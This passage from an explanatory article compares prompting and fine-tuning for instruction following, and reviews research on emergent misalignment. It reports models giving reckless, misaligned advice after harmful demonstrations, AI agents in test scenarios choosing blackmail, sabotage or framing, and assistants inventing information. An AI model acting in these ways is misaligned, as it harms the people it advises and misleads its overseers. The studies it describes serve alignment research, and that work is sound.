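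Other language models rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the averages.

| Base model | Template only, no examples | With the fixed prompt | Fine-tuned version from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | — | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the example replies mattered, since Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written ones. But a polished style can raise ratings for clarity and engagement without making the assistant much more capable. Lin and colleagues say fine-tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

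### The same examples in a prompt and in training

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, a paper from EPFL, tested the claim on MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. It reports that the three-example prompt usually fell short of the developers' own fine-tuning. With the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 on the first question and 5.31 on the follow-up, while its instruction-tuned version scored 8.27 and 7.73. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first question but only 5.04 on the follow-up, where the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03.

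Some of the prompt's success came from the settings used to choose each token rather than from the examples. In the URIAL experiments, the model always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, a base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5 on the first question without any examples and 7.0 with three. At settings that allow more random choices, the base model did much worse, while the instruction-tuned model hardly changed.

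The EPFL researchers also took the examples apart, as Min and colleagues had done for classification. These are the scores on the first question with three examples:

| Content of the examples | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
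| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone did almost as well as the full examples, which supports the claim about style. The questions helped more when there were six examples, including three chosen because they raised the benchmark score. Llama then scored 7.81 with correct pairs and 6.98 with answers alone. Mismatched pairs did serious harm, and Llama scored 2.13 with six of them. A wrong label in a classification task is still a permitted answer, but a reply to a different question demonstrates an assistant that ignores what people ask.

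The comparison with the developers' models is uneven because those had far more training data. The researchers therefore drew on the same collection of question-and-answer pairs for both methods. They tested each with 3 pairs up to as many as the context window would hold, and continued to 4,000 for fine-tuning. On the first question, Mistral 7B scored almost the same with either method up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompted score. Adding more examples to the prompt did not clearly help after about 30.

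Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on the follow-up question with both models. As examples were added to the prompt, the follow-up score fell below the base model's score with no examples. None of the examples contained a follow-up, so the prompted models apparently treated single exchanges as part of the pattern, while the fine-tuned models still handled longer conversations. Adding three two-turn examples to the fixed prompt raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.43, or to 6.71 with a line separating them from the one-turn examples. The lack of follow-ups in the examples therefore explains part of the gap, but even the best of these scores is a full point below the instruction-tuned model's.

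### Narrow bad examples and unrelated questions

A few bad replies in a prompt might also worsen a model's general conduct. Researchers first saw this effect in fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported the same effect from examples in a prompt, with no change to the weights. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context.

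In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect comes from the harmful text itself or from how the prompt presents it. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 other questions. In one condition the advice appeared as the assistant's own replies to earlier questions, and in the other the same words appeared as excerpts from documents. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice on each subject, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers.

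Presenting the advice as demonstrations rather than documents raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 points for money and 31.6 points for sports. The rate with documents was below 1%. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, but the result was similar without them. On the 35 clearly unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after demonstrations about money and 1.1% of the time after documents. One question came from someone isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off all social support to force an adjustment, whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

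Another control used harmful and harmless advice of the same length and presented each in two ways. When the prompt presented the harmful advice as material to consult, 0% of answers were misaligned for money advice and 1.4% for sports advice. When it presented the same advice as conduct to continue, the rate was 54.3% for both. With harmless advice, the rate was 0% under both presentations. The effect therefore requires both harmful advice and a prompt that presents it as an example for the next reply to follow. Human raters who did not know which condition each answer came from confirmed the main differences, but rated somewhat more answers as misaligned than the judge did.

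Unexpectedly, the gap for money was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. This differs from the S-shaped curves for personas, where more examples kept raising the probability. Perhaps a long series of reckless replies also gives the model stronger evidence that it should refuse.

Many models did not show the effect. Liu and colleagues found no gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, while Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap of 10.9 points for money. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, a system message that identified the block of advice as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in all four tests of 105 answers each. These tests did not include attacks designed to get around such a message.

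Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would also predict emergent misalignment, since a model may treat reckless examples as an instruction to be reckless. It is less clear why the model applied the examples so widely, because eight reckless replies about money fit "give reckless financial advice" as well as "be reckless about everything". For fine-tuning, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that the broad solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one, and that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier work had implied. Fine-tuning on a few good examples seemed to cure it at once, but this was largely an artefact of response length.

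Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, found that even harmless biographical facts about Hitler, given as examples in a prompt, worsened answers to unrelated questions, though they describe this as largely role-play.

### Whether examples can specify values

The case for setting conduct by example depends on an argument that its users seldom spell out:

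1. The examples are representative of the conduct that people want.
2. The model infers from them the principle that their writers had in mind.
3. It applies this principle to cases unlike the examples.
4. A few examples can therefore specify an assistant's values.

People do try to choose representative examples. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026; first published some years earlier) found that people act differently when teaching a task than when just doing it. Even standard algorithms that infer goals from behaviour learned better from the teaching demonstrations. But teachers can only include what comes to mind. The two people who wrote the 2021 conversations left out refusals, and the examples tested at EPFL contained no follow-up questions.

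People also disagree about what they want from a model. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) points out that the right conduct often depends on culture and on the assistant's purpose. Companies that deploy a model therefore often state their principles in a system prompt, but according to the paper, this may not be enough when the principles conflict and applying them takes judgement.

The examples can also differ by group. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, gave models a description of a group and survey questions with the answers its members most often chose. Llama 3.1 70B then predicted the most common answer to new questions 71.2% of the time for countries and 81.0% for American political groups, well above its scores with the description alone. The researchers also tested answers produced by a search program instead of people.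 The program started with random answers and changed them until a base model could predict each one from the others as well as possible. These answers worked just as well as examples, with scores of 71.7% and 81.9%.

This is some of the best evidence that a model infers a principle from examples. When Mahbub and colleagues used answers that were equally accurate but fitted together less well, scores fell by about eight points, and for countries the examples no longer helped. The model evidently treated the answers as signs of one outlook, because both sets would have been equally useful if it had treated them as isolated facts. But the program could only find outlooks that the base model already contained, so this is closer to recognising a task than to learning one. Predictions improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. They did not improve significantly for Nigeria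 or Russia, and they got worse for Brazil.

A model may infer a different principle from the one its teachers intended, because several principles can fit the same examples. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that even a person's choice between two replies can rest on unrelated or conflicting reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained certain preferences about cheese. The documents for the first copy attributed the preferences to affordability, and those for the second attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to favour cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the chats were identical,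 they cannot have determined which value each model adopted. Although this experiment used fine-tuning, examples in a prompt can also fit more than one principle.

A model can also copy the outward signs of a principle without following it. Askell and colleagues worried that their prompt would produce an assistant that sounded honest but falsely implied it could book a flight. Their models invented information when people questioned them as general assistants, even though the assistant in the prompt was always accurate.

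The 2021 improvement on questions about harm suggests that models can apply a principle to dissimilar cases. More recent work at Anthropic shows that correct behaviour in the examples may not be enough. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the assistant did nothing wrong reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

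They then produced new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, and removed the instructions before training. This resembles context distillation, except that the model trains on the text of the replies instead of the probabilities. The new replies more often explained the ethical reasons for acting well, and the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset worked at least as well, even though in its examples the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Examples can therefore affect conduct in situations very different from their own, but these worked well because they explained the reasons for acting well. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it is best to both teach the principles and demonstrate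 them.

A model can also apply a bad principle widely. Gemini carried recklessness from financial advice over to a question about loneliness, which is the kind of transfer the argument depends on, but with the wrong principle. Such a principle can remain even after developers seem to have removed it. *Conditional misalignment* examined common remedies for fine-tuned models, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or training on them afterwards. The misconduct could still return when a prompt contained cues from the original bad examples, so a developer who tested only with ordinary questions could have missed it.
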